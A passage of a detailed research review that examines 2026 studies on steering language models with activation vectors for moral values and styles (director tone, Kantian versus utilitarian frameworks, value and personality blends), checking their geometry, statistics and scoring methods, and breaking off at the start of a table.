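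Results on the paper's own measure of moral language contradict the safety claim. Under pure Scorsese steering, the average score over the same four strengths fell to about zero for positive moral language and rose to about one for negative moral language. The Scorsese vector could hardly have had a larger effect on this measure, and it needed no greater steering strength than the Spielberg vector.

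*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) allows a partial test of the two explanations. It compared four versions of the open model OLMo 32B, released after pretraining and after each of three later training stages. Each version continued the openings of 3,023 short stories from *The New Yorker*, and a classifier labelled the main emotion of every sentence.

| Text | Sentences expressing conflict | Neutral sentences |
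|---|---|---|
| Human continuation | about 20% | about 29% |
| Model after pretraining | about 47% | about 13% |
| Model after all later stages | about 7.5% | about 45% |

These figures don't fit the pretraining explanation well. If pretraining had entrenched gentle, optimistic stories, the first version of the model should have written less conflict than people do, but it wrote more than twice as much. The figures fit the alignment training explanation better, since the later stages removed most of the conflict. The trend was similar in Qwen2.5-32B, where the combined share of conflict, surprise and curiosity fell from 67.6% in the pretrained version to 38.9% in the tuned one. But tuning seems to have made the stories more neutral rather than more hopeful. In OLMo, the share of sentences expressing warmth changed comparatively little after the first of the later stages.

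The comparison is indirect, because Li and colleagues did not steer the models, and a sentence about a quarrel need not be morally dark. Sahoo and Shenk were surprised that their pure Spielberg texts contained little moral language of either kind. They propose that the model conveyed optimism through narrative conventions instead of explicit moral terms. The comparison suggests another explanation, which is that a tuned model may narrate neutrally and so get the same scores with or without a Spielberg vector.

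### The geometry of the mixtures

Sahoo and Shenk also compare the mixed vector with each director's vector to see whether one dominates. They report that the mixture is equally close to both at α ≈ 0.4, where its cosine similarity with each is about 0.77. They say this point comes before the midpoint because the Spielberg vector has more influence.

This cannot be right for two vectors of length one, because their cosines with the mixture must be equal at α = 0.5, where both are 0.80. At α = 0.4, the mixture should have a cosine of 0.88 with Spielberg and 0.71 with Scorsese.

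Unequal vector lengths would move the crossing, but in the wrong direction for the paper's explanation. If the Spielberg vector were longer, the mixture would need more than half its weight on Scorsese to be equally close to both. A crossing at 0.4 would require the Scorsese vector to be 1.5 times as long as the Spielberg vector. Unequal lengths would not explain the 0.77 either, because a mixture equally close to both vectors bisects the angle between them whatever their lengths, so its cosine with each is still 0.80. Averaging over layers could lower the figure, but only if the angle between the two vectors varied enormously from layer to layer.

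The mistake may be just a misread plot, and it doesn't affect the generated texts. But the geometry of two equally long vectors doesn't support the idea that one dominates the other.

Sahoo and Shenk also argue that the model represents moral tone along a single direction, because both directors' vectors had their largest effects on moral tone at layer 28, in opposite directions. But if the vectors were on opposite sides of neutral along one direction, their cosine would be close to −1, and the reported value is 0.29. Part of each vector might lie along such a direction, but most of it would have to be something else. Two vectors can also have their largest effects at the same layer without sharing a mechanism. As Sahoo and Shenk note, earlier research generally places high-level meaning in the upper-middle layers, so we would expect many pairs of concepts to peak there.

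### Why mixtures were more fluent

At high strength, mixtures produced more fluent text than either director alone. The improvement in perplexity was about tenfold. Sahoo and Shenk explain this by the length of the mixture. Writing c for the cosine between the two vectors,

|v_α|² = 1 − 2α(1 − α)(1 − c)

which is smallest at α = 0.5. At strength 1.5, a single director's vector has length 1.50 and the equal mixture has length 1.20. If perplexity rises exponentially with length once steering is strong, a 20% reduction could account for a large improvement.

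This is probably the soundest explanation in the study, but it requires perplexity to rise very steeply with vector length. If shortening the vector by 0.3 lowers perplexity tenfold, raising the strength of a single vector from 1.5 to 2 should increase perplexity roughly fiftyfold.

The practical advice they draw from it does not follow. They recommend mixing two opposed directions because this can preserve coherence better than a single direction "at equivalent total magnitude". But if mixtures are more fluent because they are shorter, the advantage should disappear once the magnitudes are equal. The experiment allows a nearly fair comparison, since the equal mixture at strength 2 has length 1.61, slightly more than a single vector at strength 1.5. If the mixture were still much more fluent in this comparison, length could not be the whole explanation, and the advice might be right.

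The implausibly long sentences reported for equal mixtures at high strength also make it risky to treat low perplexity as a sign of coherence. The token count may have included the prompt, or the unit may have been characters, since 300 characters is a long but normal sentence of about fifty words. If the model really was writing without full stops, low perplexity is weaker evidence of coherence, because repetitive text is easy to predict and can have low perplexity while being unreadable.

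### Did mixing create moral complexity?

With a quarter of the weight on Scorsese, the average score was about 0.60 for positive moral language and 0.40 for negative. Both were higher than under pure Spielberg steering, and the positive score was the highest at any weight. Sahoo and Shenk call this "genuine moral complexity" and compare it to the tension writers create by setting moral forces against each other. They suggest writers could add a small amount of an opposing vector to deepen a story.

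The scores are averages over 200 texts, across all four strengths. They could come from 200 texts that each mix hope with cruelty, or equally from 120 entirely positive texts and 80 entirely negative ones. The second possibility is plausible because the two scores add up to one, both here and under pure Scorsese steering, as they would if the classifier divided its probability among competing labels. A score of 0.60 would then mean that the classifier called some texts positive and others negative, or that it was unsure.

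A text that contains both kinds of language may merely juxtapose them. Suppose one story reads, "Maria forgave her father. That night, across the river, two men beat a shopkeeper for his takings." Another reads, "Maria could clear her father only by naming the shopkeeper, and she knew they would kill him for it." A measure of positive and negative moral language might give both stories the same score. Only the second relates its moral considerations to each other, and a score for integrative complexity could detect that.

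The study's other measures make the result harder to interpret. A separate score for moral valence, on which lower means darker, reached its minimum of about −0.38 at the same mixture, one quarter Scorsese. These texts contained more positive than negative moral language, yet their valence was darker than that of the pure Scorsese texts, whose moral language was entirely negative. The director classifier also attributed the quarter-Scorsese texts to Spielberg with near certainty. If the optimistic vector had suppressed the dark one, these texts should have had a high valence.

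The measures probably disagree because they respond to different features of the text, although the stories could also be complex, with hopeful plots set in a violent world. For example, the director classifier might respond to spaceships and soldiers, and the valence score to words about death, which are common in war films with a redemptive ending. Unless we know which features each measure responds to, we can't use any of the three to tell which value dominated.

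The abstract on the workshop's page is worded slightly more cautiously in places than the one in the paper, and describes the fluency result as "consistent with" the length explanation. But it repeats the dominance claim and the conclusion that competing directions can "amplify narrative complexity". Nobody seems to have published a replication.

Positive moral language was higher at one quarter Scorsese than with either director's vector alone, which deserves a follow-up because a linear response would have put it between the two. The mixed vector is shorter than the pure ones, but this is unlikely to explain the result by itself, since the equal mixture is shorter still and scored lower. The one-quarter mixture also points in nearly the same direction as the Spielberg vector, with a cosine of 0.96. With 200 texts, the standard error of a share of 0.60 is only about 0.035, though it would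 be larger if the texts came from a handful of prompts.

### Reusing the existing texts

The 1,000 texts already contain most of what is needed to test for an interaction between the vectors. At strength 2, the mixture with a quarter of the weight on Scorsese is

2(0.75v_Spielberg + 0.25v_Scorsese) = 1.5v_Spielberg + 0.5v_Scorsese

Sahoo and Shenk also steered with the two parts of this sum separately, using Spielberg alone at strength 1.5 and Scorsese alone at strength 0.5. They did the same for the parts of the other two mixtures at strength 2 and of the equal mixture at strength 1. For each mixture, one can add the changes from the baseline that the two parts produced separately and compare the total with the change under the mixture. Only the baseline is missing, so 50 unsteered texts from the same model and prompts would be enough to start.

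This comparison could rule out a simple alternative to moral amplification, which is that a strong Spielberg vector suppresses all moral language. If so, replacing a quarter of it with Scorsese would restore some moral language just by weakening Spielberg, and Spielberg alone at strength 1.5 would show the same recovery. If the mixture had a much larger effect than the two parts together, there would be an interaction to explain, and human readers could check whether the stories relate their moral forces to each other or only contain them.

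Even then, the result would be about the tone of fiction. A film can be hopeful in one scene and brutal in the next without sacrificing either quality, and an audience may prefer the mix. But a court deciding whether the police may open a suspect's messages has to choose between opposing values, and none of the study's prompts or scores required the model to do that.

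## Do vectors built for rival values carry those values?

A blend can combine freedom with security only if v_F contains something specific to freedom and v_S something specific to security. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) tested this assumption on two rival theories of ethics and found that it largely failed. They also steered with an equal blend of the two vectors, so their study is probably the most direct test yet of blending rival values.

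Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, and act utilitarianism judges it by the welfare it produces. The two disagree when a lie would save a life, but they often reach the same verdict for different reasons. A Kantian won't deceive a friend because deception treats the friend merely as a means, while a utilitarian won't because the lie would reduce overall welfare. Xu and Sun therefore scored the reasons in an answer and ignored its verdict.

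### Comparing a vector with its rival

Xu and Sun gave 64 moral dilemmas to each of three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, under different instructions. A neutral instruction asked for a decision and a concise explanation. Another defined one of the two frameworks and asked for the same under it. Xu and Sun recorded the activation of the final prompt token at layer 20 of 32, subtracted the neutral activation from the framework one, and averaged the differences. The results are pole-versus-neutral vectors, but they come from instructions, not from texts that argue for a value.

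Xu and Sun then added each vector at layer 20 while the model answered eight new dilemmas. A judge model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored every answer on each framework, giving 0 to 2 points each for the standard the answer used, how the answer applied it to the situation, and how well it supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score from 0 to 1. An answer earned no points for only naming a framework.

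Selectivity measures how far an instruction or a vector moves an answer toward one framework and not toward both. If ΔK and ΔU are the changes in the Kantian and utilitarian scores from the baseline output, selectivity toward the Kantian side is

ΔK − ΔU

For the Kantian framework, specificity is the Kantian score under the Kantian vector minus the Kantian score under the utilitarian vector. Xu and Sun calculate the corresponding difference for the utilitarian framework and report the average of the two.

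In one of the dilemmas, a teacher who suspects a student of cheating can follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both frameworks. When the instruction named Kantian deontology, the scores were 1.00 and 0.00, so its selectivity was

(1.00 − 0.83) − (0.00 − 0.83) = 1.00

Both scores stayed at 0.83 under either vector, so selectivity and specificity were zero. The steered answers differ from the unsteered one by a few phrases. For example, the Kantian vector changed "established procedures" to "established policies".

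The rival vector is a stricter control than a random one. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.30 because it makes the model argue more carefully, the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.10, and a random vector changes nothing. On the Kantian score alone, the Kantian vector beats the random vector by 0.30 and appears to work. Specificity, the matching vector's effect minus the rival's, is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 on the Kantian score and 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 on the utilitarian score. The average is zero, as it should be for two vectors that differ only in general strength.

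Before scoring the test dilemmas, Xu and Sun set 1/12, or half a rubric point, as the smallest useful difference. They concluded that a pair of vectors fell short only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its specificity was below 1/12. A bound that low is stronger evidence than a failure to find a difference, which could just mean the experiment was too small.

### Instructions separate the frameworks and vectors do not

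Naming or defining a framework raised its score and lowered its rival's in every model. The vectors moved both scores alike.

| Model | Selectivity of instructions (named, defined) | Highest upper bound on the vectors' specificity | Identical answers from the two vectors (lower, higher strength) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74, 0.80 | 0.05 | 20%, 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.93, 0.90 | 0.03 | 19%, 8% |
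| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.02 | 59%, 31% |

Every bound is below 1/12, or 0.083. Xu and Sun also tested their main setting on 24 more dilemmas. Across all 32 dilemmas, the average specificity was 0.021 in Llama, 0.012 in OLMo and 0.001 in Qwen.

The identical answers are useful because they don't depend on a judge. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of them differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed the text in exactly the same way. In Qwen, most matched the unsteered answer because the vectors were often too weak to change anything, so Qwen's result is less informative than the other two.

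The main experiment steered at no more than half of the vectors' natural length (the length of the average difference between the two instructions), so it is reasonable to worry about steering strength. Xu and Sun therefore also steered at one and two times the natural length. At twice the natural length, specificity was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo. OLMo's figure is above the margin, but both vectors lowered its utilitarian score, and the Kantian vector lowered it more than the utilitarian vector did.

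On four dilemmas that Xu and Sun used for development, three vector settings would have passed an ordinary reliability check. They raised their own target's score by 0.09 or 0.10, beat random vectors and kept the text coherent. On the eight test dilemmas, the same settings lowered that score by 0.07, 0.06 and 0.02. The early gains were probably luck, since they were the best results among many settings on very few dilemmas.

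### What the two vectors have in common

The average cosine between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo. Their specific component, which is half the difference between them, therefore makes up only 5 to 8% of a vector's squared length, and the shared component makes up the rest.

Xu and Sun think that the shared component is mainly a request to apply some framework. To test this, they built a vector from an instruction to apply an ethical framework without saying which. Because the framework instructions were longer than the neutral one, they also built a vector from non-moral filler as long as the framework definitions. The shared component was closer to the unnamed-framework vector than to the filler vector at every layer, and steering with the filler vector changed neither score. Vectors for three other ethical theories also contained the shared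 component.

The component shared by the ethical vectors may not be specific to ethics. Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also produced vectors with a large shared component, and its cosine with the ethical one was about 0.7. Vectors v_F and v_S built from instructions such as "answer from the standpoint of freedom" are therefore likely to have a lot in common. Their average might make the model adopt some standpoint without determining which one.

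*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* interprets a similar result differently. Across 13 open models and six moral systems, it finds that each system has its own direction but that the directions can substitute for one another in steering. It describes what they share as endorsement. On a question about a surveillance policy, an endorsement direction should change how readily the model approves, whereas a request to apply a framework should change the kind of reasons it gives. Xu and Sun's scores can't be used to distinguish these interpretations because they don't measure verdicts.

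Other ways of building vectors may give more distinct ones. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) trained classifiers to detect six moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern such as authority. The average cosine between the classifiers' directions was 0.23 to 0.27, depending on the layer. At a cosine of 0.25, the specific component would have about 38% of a vector's squared length. Both the concepts and the method differ from Xu and Sun's, so it isn't clear which explains the difference in results. Distinct directions also don't necessarily steer a model toward distinct values.

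### Steering with an equal blend

Xu and Sun also steered with the shared component alone, which is the equal blend of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors. The cosine between those two vectors is 0.85 to 0.90, so if they are equally long, their blend has a cosine of about 0.97 with each. The blend should therefore act much like either vector alone, and it roughly did.

At its natural length, the blended vector moved answers toward the Kantian side in every model, so at first sight it seems to favour that value. Its selectivity was between a seventh and a third of what an instruction achieved.

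Much of the effect may be unrelated to either value. A random vector of the same length also moved answers toward the Kantian side, by about a tenth of the instructions' selectivity, because it lowered the utilitarian score without changing the Kantian score. The blend's effect clearly exceeded the random vector's only in OLMo, by 0.13 at the blend's natural length and 0.28 at twice that length. In Llama and Qwen, the difference could have been zero.

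Even OLMo's excess of 0.13 is modest, about a seventh of its selectivity of 0.90 under the defined instructions. The larger excess, at twice the natural length, is harder to trust because at least one of OLMo's two framework vectors reduced coherence or factual accuracy beyond Xu and Sun's limits at that length. The blend is almost the same vector, so it may have caused similar damage. The estimates also come from only 16 answers per model, since each of the eight dilemmas appeared once before the instruction and once after it.

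Averaged over the three models, both framework scores moved in the same direction under the blended vector. The lean is therefore better described as a general shift that affected the two scores unequally than as one framework gaining at the other's expense. Both scores probably fell, the utilitarian one further, given how the separate vectors affected that score in OLMo.

The utilitarian vector alone also moved answers toward the Kantian side, so the Kantian half of the blend did not overpower the utilitarian half. An experimenter who tested only the blend would have wrongly reported that it did. For a blend of freedom and security, the same mistake would be to attribute to v_S a lean toward security that v_F also produces.

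Xu and Sun assumed before the experiment that the shared component would favour neither framework, but this was wrong, at least in OLMo. If the two vectors are equally long, the lean must come from the later layers or from the scoring. Perhaps a model responds to a request for ethical theory by writing about principles and duties, which a judge would tend to count as Kantian.

The scoring is also a plausible cause of the Kantian lean. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, rescored a subset of the answers from the main experiment. Its utilitarian scores correlated with the first judge's at 0.43 to 0.68, depending on the model, but its Kantian scores correlated at only 0.22 to 0.34 and were 0.26 to 0.39 lower on average. A constant gap would cancel when each answer is compared with the baseline, but disagreement about which answers are Kantian would not. The Kantian lean is therefore less certain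 than the finding that the two vectors are interchangeable. Both judges' scores support that finding, and so do the identical answers, which don't depend on a judge.

An equal blend also removes the part of the vectors that can steer a model towards one framework over the other. Xu and Sun steered along this part, the specific component, alone. At its natural length it did no better than a random vector. Larger doses produced between a quarter and four tenths of the instructions' selectivity while the text remained acceptable, compared with at most an eighth for a random vector of similar length. At eight times the natural length, OLMo's answers ran on until they reached the token limit.

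### Why an instruction does more than a vector

The vectors might have performed poorly because an average over 64 dilemmas fits a new dilemma badly. To check this, Xu and Sun calculated the difference between the framework and neutral activations separately for each test dilemma. Adding this difference gives the final prompt token exactly the layer-20 activation it would have had under the framework instruction. Specificity was still only 0.00 in Llama, 0.06 in OLMo and 0.02 in Qwen.

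They next ran the model with the Kantian instruction, stored the final prompt token's activations at every layer, and copied them into a run with the neutral instruction. This exactly reproduces the Kantian run's probabilities for the first token of the answer. But the full answers showed almost none of the separation that instructions produce, and specificity was within 0.02 of zero in all three models. In Llama, copying the Kantian state and copying the utilitarian state led to the same answer in 9 of 16 cases.

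This happens because a transformer's attention layers use the stored activations at all earlier positions to compute each new token. When the model computes the second token of the answer, the instruction's positions still contain a neutral request for a decision, and changing one later position doesn't replace a paragraph about Kant. Matching the first token may achieve little anyway, because all the answers that Xu and Sun print for the cheating dilemma begin with the word "Decision".

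If v_F and v_S are built from the last token of an instruction, they may capture that the prompt contains a request for a point of view but little about which one, because most of that information may stay at earlier positions. Averaging the vectors would then combine two requests for a point of view and very little of either value.

### Optimism and pessimism

The method does separate some opposites. Xu and Sun also used it to build vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone, and scored every answer for both tones. The table compares the results for these vectors with those for the frameworks, all at twice the vectors' natural length.

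| Model | Selectivity of tone instructions | Specificity of tone vectors | Specificity of framework vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.95 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Each tone vector moved answers toward its own tone, and the second judge's figures were similar. So the weak results for the frameworks aren't simply due to steering failing at layer 20 in these models.

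The cosine between the tone vectors was 0.2 to 0.5, so the component specific to each vector makes up 25 to 40% of its squared length. Xu and Sun infer that a vector controls whatever its construction varies, and that two vectors are interchangeable when they share most of that variation. This fits both the tones and the frameworks, but these are only two pairs, and they also differ in other ways. For instance, tone shows in word choice, while applying a moral theory takes an argument.

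Freedom and security could resemble either pair. Vectors built from instructions to adopt a value will probably behave more like those for the ethical frameworks. Vectors built from speeches about liberty and speeches about public safety may differ more, as those for the moral foundations do. Model size may also matter, since all three models here are small by current standards and a larger one might represent the two values more separately.

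### Steering along a contrast between rules and outcomes

Two other studies from 2026 steered models along a contrast between rules and outcomes, and both report an effect. They don't directly contradict Xu and Sun's result for the equal blend, because an equal blend cancels that contrast.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) let a user choose weights for utilitarianism and deontology that add up to one. At selected layers, their method finds a direction for each framework and adjusts the activations so that their projections on the two directions match the weights. Equal weights make the two projections equal. For example, if the directions are at right angles, projections of 5 on deontology and 3 on utilitarianism both become 4.

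The edit by Yuan and colleagues works in nearly the opposite way to an equal blend. It removes the difference between those projections and adds nothing along what the two directions have in common. An equal blend would add the same amount in both directions, so the projections would become, say, 7 and 5, and the difference between them would remain.

The method works well by its own measure. On 495 everyday dilemmas from an internet forum, the equal setting gave an average utilitarian share of 51% in Llama 2 and 52% in Vicuna, compared with 62% and 81% without steering. The share is calculated from the model's probabilities for the first token of "utilitarianism" and of "deontology" after the words "From a". Because one framework's share can rise only if the other's falls, the measure can't detect an answer that uses both.

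Xu and Sun's objection that Yuan and colleagues did not use a competing framing as a control is too harsh in one respect, because the results include both targets on the same scale. In a simpler version of the method, which suppresses one framework's pathway, the utilitarian share in Llama 2 was 84% with utilitarianism as the target and 20% with deontology, compared with 61% and 15% in Vicuna. The two targets clearly have different effects, but steering Vicuna towards utilitarianism made it less likely to name utilitarianism, lowering the share from 81% without steering to 61%.

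The measure is the bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues chose which units to suppress partly by how well they matched the output vector for the first token of the framework's name, and then scored the probability of that same token. The model may have learned to announce a framework without changing its reasons, which would earn no credit under Xu and Sun's rubric. Yuan and colleagues also report a human evaluation that supports their method, so the effect may go beyond the label. When Xu and Sun steered their own models with a simple difference vector between the frameworks, at its natural length, they got about a tenth of the selectivity they got from the instructions.

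*Rule vs. Consequence* contrasts questions that cite a social rule and ask whether an action is acceptable with questions that ask the same in view of the outcomes for those involved. A classifier learned the direction that separates the two kinds of question. Adding this direction in Qwen2.5-7B changed the log-odds of "acceptable" over "unacceptable" by an average of 1.7, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for two random vectors.

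The more interesting test used ten scenarios in which judging by the rule and judging by the outcomes lead to opposite verdicts. Steering raised the number of correct answers from four to seven on the rule-framed questions and left it at eight on the outcome-framed ones. Shi, the study's author, argues that a general push toward "acceptable" would have changed both. But the study also suggests that the model was already confident about the outcome-framed questions, which would explain the difference without any effect specific to rules. The difference between three changed answers in ten and none in ten could also easily be chance (p ≈ 0.2).

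Shi claims only to have found that the model is sensitive to how someone asks a question, not that it contains moral theories. On 32 newly worded questions, a simple keyword search identified the framing 75% of the time, while the classifier did so 59% of the time. The direction also did not predict which style of reasoning the model used on neutral questions. The study has no separate vectors for rules and outcomes, so it doesn't show what their average would do.

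| Study | What the direction contrasts | What the researchers scored | Can both frameworks score higher at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Sun | Each framework with a neutral request, and the two frameworks with each other | How far the reasons apply each framework | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | Deontology with utilitarianism | Which framework the answer names | No |
| *Rule vs.Consequence* | Rule-framed with outcome-framed questions | "Acceptable" against "unacceptable" | Not scored |

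Earlier work by Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, gives another reason to doubt that a direction named after a theory represents that theory. They trained classifiers on the activations of six models for five ethical frameworks, including deontology and utilitarianism. A classifier trained on deontology was right 67% of the time about virtue, but one trained on common-sense morality was right only 51% of the time about justice, so the classifiers did not treat all the frameworks as a single scale from good to bad. However, their predictions changed a good deal when the researchers reworded the scenarios, so they had learned the benchmark's style as well as its ethics.

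Steering along these directions changed whether the models preferred option A or option B, but it did not make their ethical judgments more accurate. A possible explanation is that each utilitarian question was a choice between two situations, one more pleasant than the other, so a classifier could learn the position of the right answer.

Xu and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each dilemma on which the deontological and utilitarian classifiers confidently disagreed. The models' choices varied more on these than on dilemmas with little disagreement, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. One explanation is that competing values make a model switch between verdicts instead of reconciling the values. But a dilemma's difficulty could cause both the disagreement and the varying choices, and Xu and colleagues did not control for it.

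### Answers that apply both frameworks

None of these studies measured whether an answer relates the two frameworks. Even Xu and Sun's separate scores can't show whether an answer combines them or only places them side by side. OLMo's unsteered answer about the cheating student scored 0.83 on both, yet it just lists considerations such as fairness, harm to an innocent student and due process. Following the school's policy serves them all, so there was no need to choose between them.

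A better test would use dilemmas in which the frameworks recommend different actions, such as whether to tell a lie that saves a life, and would score the answers on how far they integrate the frameworks. As a first look, coders could compare the 16 blended answers from each model in Xu and Sun's study with the unsteered ones. The three models together give 48 answers per condition, enough to detect a large increase in syntheses but not a small one.

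## Does one value usually win when several are steered at once?

When researchers steer a model toward several targets at once, one often has a stronger effect than the others. But of five 2026 studies that tried this, only one included opposed values, and it used written instructions instead of vectors. The other four added vectors for targets that a text can easily satisfy together. None of the five directly shows what an equal blend of freedom and security vectors would do.

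*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, ICML 2026) used prompts to tell models which values to hold and how strongly. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown) combined vectors for writing styles such as a formal tone or rhetorical questions. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues, 2026) combined personality traits, and *SYNC* (Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues, 2026) combined undesirable traits such as power-seeking. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) steered the language of an answer together with a behaviour such as brevity.

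| Study | Targets steered at once | Do the targets oppose each other? | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Two or five values | Some pairs do | Instruction |
| Subbiah and colleagues | Two to four writing styles | No | Vectors |
| Hoppe and colleagues | Three personality traits | No | Vectors |
| Wicaksana and colleagues | Three or four undesirable traits | No | Vectors |
| Kang and colleagues | A language and one or two behaviours | No | Vectors |

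### Scoring how strongly an answer supports a value

Kim and colleagues wanted to score answers from −10 (strongly opposes a value) to 10 (strongly supports it). When they asked judge models for this number directly, the models disagreed on whether the text supported or opposed the value for 48% of texts. Judges are more consistent when they only have to pick which text supports a value more.

The researchers therefore collected about 10,000 texts for each of 32 values, had language models compare them in pairs, and fitted a score θ to each text. In the model they fitted, the probability that a judge ranks text i first in a group is

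exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

To score a new answer, a judge ranks it three times, each time alongside a different set of five of these reference texts, chosen to cover the whole range. The answer's score is the one that makes the observed rankings most probable. An answer one point above a reference text should beat it about 73% of the time. With rankings, disagreement over whether a text showed support or opposition fell to 29% of texts, and the scores agreed with human choices on 85% of pairs.

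Kim and colleagues fitted the scores for each value separately, so a 6 for security and a 4 for self-direction don't mean that the answer favours security. Comparing each score with its baseline is safer, though a one-point change may still mean something different for each value. The scores also don't measure whether an answer relates the two values, and the printed prompts' 100-word limit left answers little room to do so.

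### Opposed values in one instruction

Each prompt in the two-value experiment described a person's attitude to two values. The person strongly valued both, strongly valued the first and slightly valued the second, did the reverse, or strongly rejected both. Kim and colleagues also tried steering vectors on Qwen3-32B, but only for one value at a time, and found that the vectors gave limited control.

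When the two values were similar, their effects roughly added up, and the changes followed the requested ratio. When the values were opposed, models tended to favour one over the other. This was clearest when the person was supposed to reject both values. One score then fell sharply, while the other fell only a little or even rose. In the reported example of conformity and hedonism, two of Schwartz's basic values, conformity dominated.

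Conformity may dominate because it is hard to steer even alone, rather than because it opposes the other value. On one set of questions, the average score for benevolence was −3.3 when the model was told to reject it and 6.5 when told to value it. For conformity, the averages were 4.7 and 7.1. A value that still scores 4.7 when the model is told to reject it will look dominant when steered alongside almost any other value.

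Even this resistance depends on how the instruction is worded. When it described conformity by two of its parts, following rules and avoiding upsetting other people, the average under rejection was −1.7 instead of 4.7. Hedonism also resists negative instructions on its own, so if it fell sharply only in combination with conformity, that would suggest that the two instructions interact. The published charts show the changes as arrows without numbers, so readers can't check this.

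The pair closest to freedom and security was liberty and authority, from a theory of moral foundations, but Kim and colleagues give no figures for it. They paired self-direction with stimulation, a similar value, and did not test it against security. Such a test could mislead, because in their single-value results security already scored high by default, so instructions could lower it much more easily than raise it. If a prompt asked for more of both values, self-direction might rise further simply because it had more room, and freedom would seem to win.

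In a further experiment, the prompt gave five values at once: one strongly valued, two slightly valued, one slightly rejected and one strongly rejected. The strongly valued one largely determined the answer. When one of two related values was valued and the other rejected, such as universalism strongly valued and benevolence strongly rejected, the valued one usually prevailed and the rejected one moved only toward neutral. Overlap in meaning could explain this, since an answer that expresses concern for everyone will usually sound caring toward friends too. Conformity could even fall when it was slightly valued and universalism was strongly valued.

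This dominance is weaker than what an equal blend would need to show, because the prompt ranked the values. In one example, the person strongly valued pleasure, slightly valued achievement and power, and had to choose between donating to charity and buying a luxury. All six printed answers favoured the luxury. In GLM-4-32B's explanation, the slight value for success did not outweigh the enjoyment. That answer comes fairly close to a synthesis because it states a ranking, but the ranking came from the instruction. A blended vector also has numerical weights, but the prompt does not state them.

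### Two style vectors at once

Subbiah and colleagues built 36 vectors, each from the difference between text written in a style and text written to avoid it. They first found the layer and strength at which each vector worked best alone in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. They then combined pairs in four ways:

- The orthogonalised method removes from one vector its component along the other, then adds both at full strength.
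- The different-layers method adds each vector at full strength in its own layer.
- The tuned mean averages the two vectors after multiplying each by its best strength.
- The unit-length mean scales both vectors to length one, averages them, and multiplies the result by a common strength. This is an equal blend of unit vectors.

If the two vectors had different best layers, the orthogonalised method and the tuned mean also added each vector at its own best layer. A judge model scored the results from 0 to 100.

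| Model and method | First trait | Second trait | Fall from the single-trait average | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalised | 45.2 | 48.3 | 28.5 | 36.8 |
| Qwen, different layers | 51.3 | 48.5 | 26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 43.2 | 47.6 | 29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit length, layer 16 | 39.4 | 33.5 | 40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit length, layer 20 | 63.0 | 49.7 | 20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalised | 63.9 | 49.0 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
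| Llama, different layers | 55.2 | 50.7 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 61.9 | 42.8 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit length, layer 16 | 51.0 | 41.4 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit length, layer 20 | 55.8 | 42.6 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

The paper describes the fall in trait expression as at least 15%, but the figures in its table are points on a 100-point scale, so the relative fall is larger. Traits steered alone averaged about 72 to 77 points, and adding a second vector reduced those scores by 22% to 52%.

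Only the unit-length means reached the researchers' coherence threshold of 75, possibly because they steer more weakly. For single traits, the search covered strengths of roughly one to five times a vector's natural length, whereas the unit-length mean applies each vector at only about its natural length. Weaker steering therefore probably explains some of the fall in expression. The orthogonalised and different-layers methods keep both vectors at full strength, but their coherence scores were between 37 and 56, and a style is hard to recognise in damaged text. So none of the methods cleanly measures how much two vectors interfere with each other.

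One trait dominated to some degree in many cases. The gap between the two averages was 19 points for Llama's tuned mean and 13 for Qwen's unit-length mean at layer 20. But averages over many pairs can hide dominance, because the first trait may win in some pairs and lose in others.

The published standard errors allow a rough check of whether one trait gained at the other's expense. If r is the correlation between the two traits' scores, then

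SE²(average) = [SE²(first) + SE²(second) + 2r · SE(first) · SE(second)]/4

For Qwen's unit-length mean at layer 16, the standard errors are 5.4 and 5.2 for the two traits and 3.7 for their average, which implies a correlation between the traits' scores of r ≈ −0.03. For Llama at the same layer, r ≈ 0.03. These two settings produced the most coherent text. Direct competition between traits should have made r clearly negative. The calculation assumes that all three errors come from the same set of answers. If so, a trait's success depended little on how well its partner did, which fits the explanation that some traits are easier to steer than others better than the explanation that traits compete. Opposed values could behave differently.

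### When every target gets weaker

Vectors can also interfere with each other without any of them winning. Hoppe and colleagues tried to make Llama 3 8B more extraverted, more neurotic and less agreeable. For each trait, they trained a linear classifier to separate high-trait from low-trait activations, and used the classifier's weights, scaled to length one, as the steering vector. A judge model scored the answers to a personality questionnaire from 1 to 5.

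| Condition | Extraversion (aim: higher) | Neuroticism (aim: higher) | Agreeableness (aim: lower) | Perplexity |
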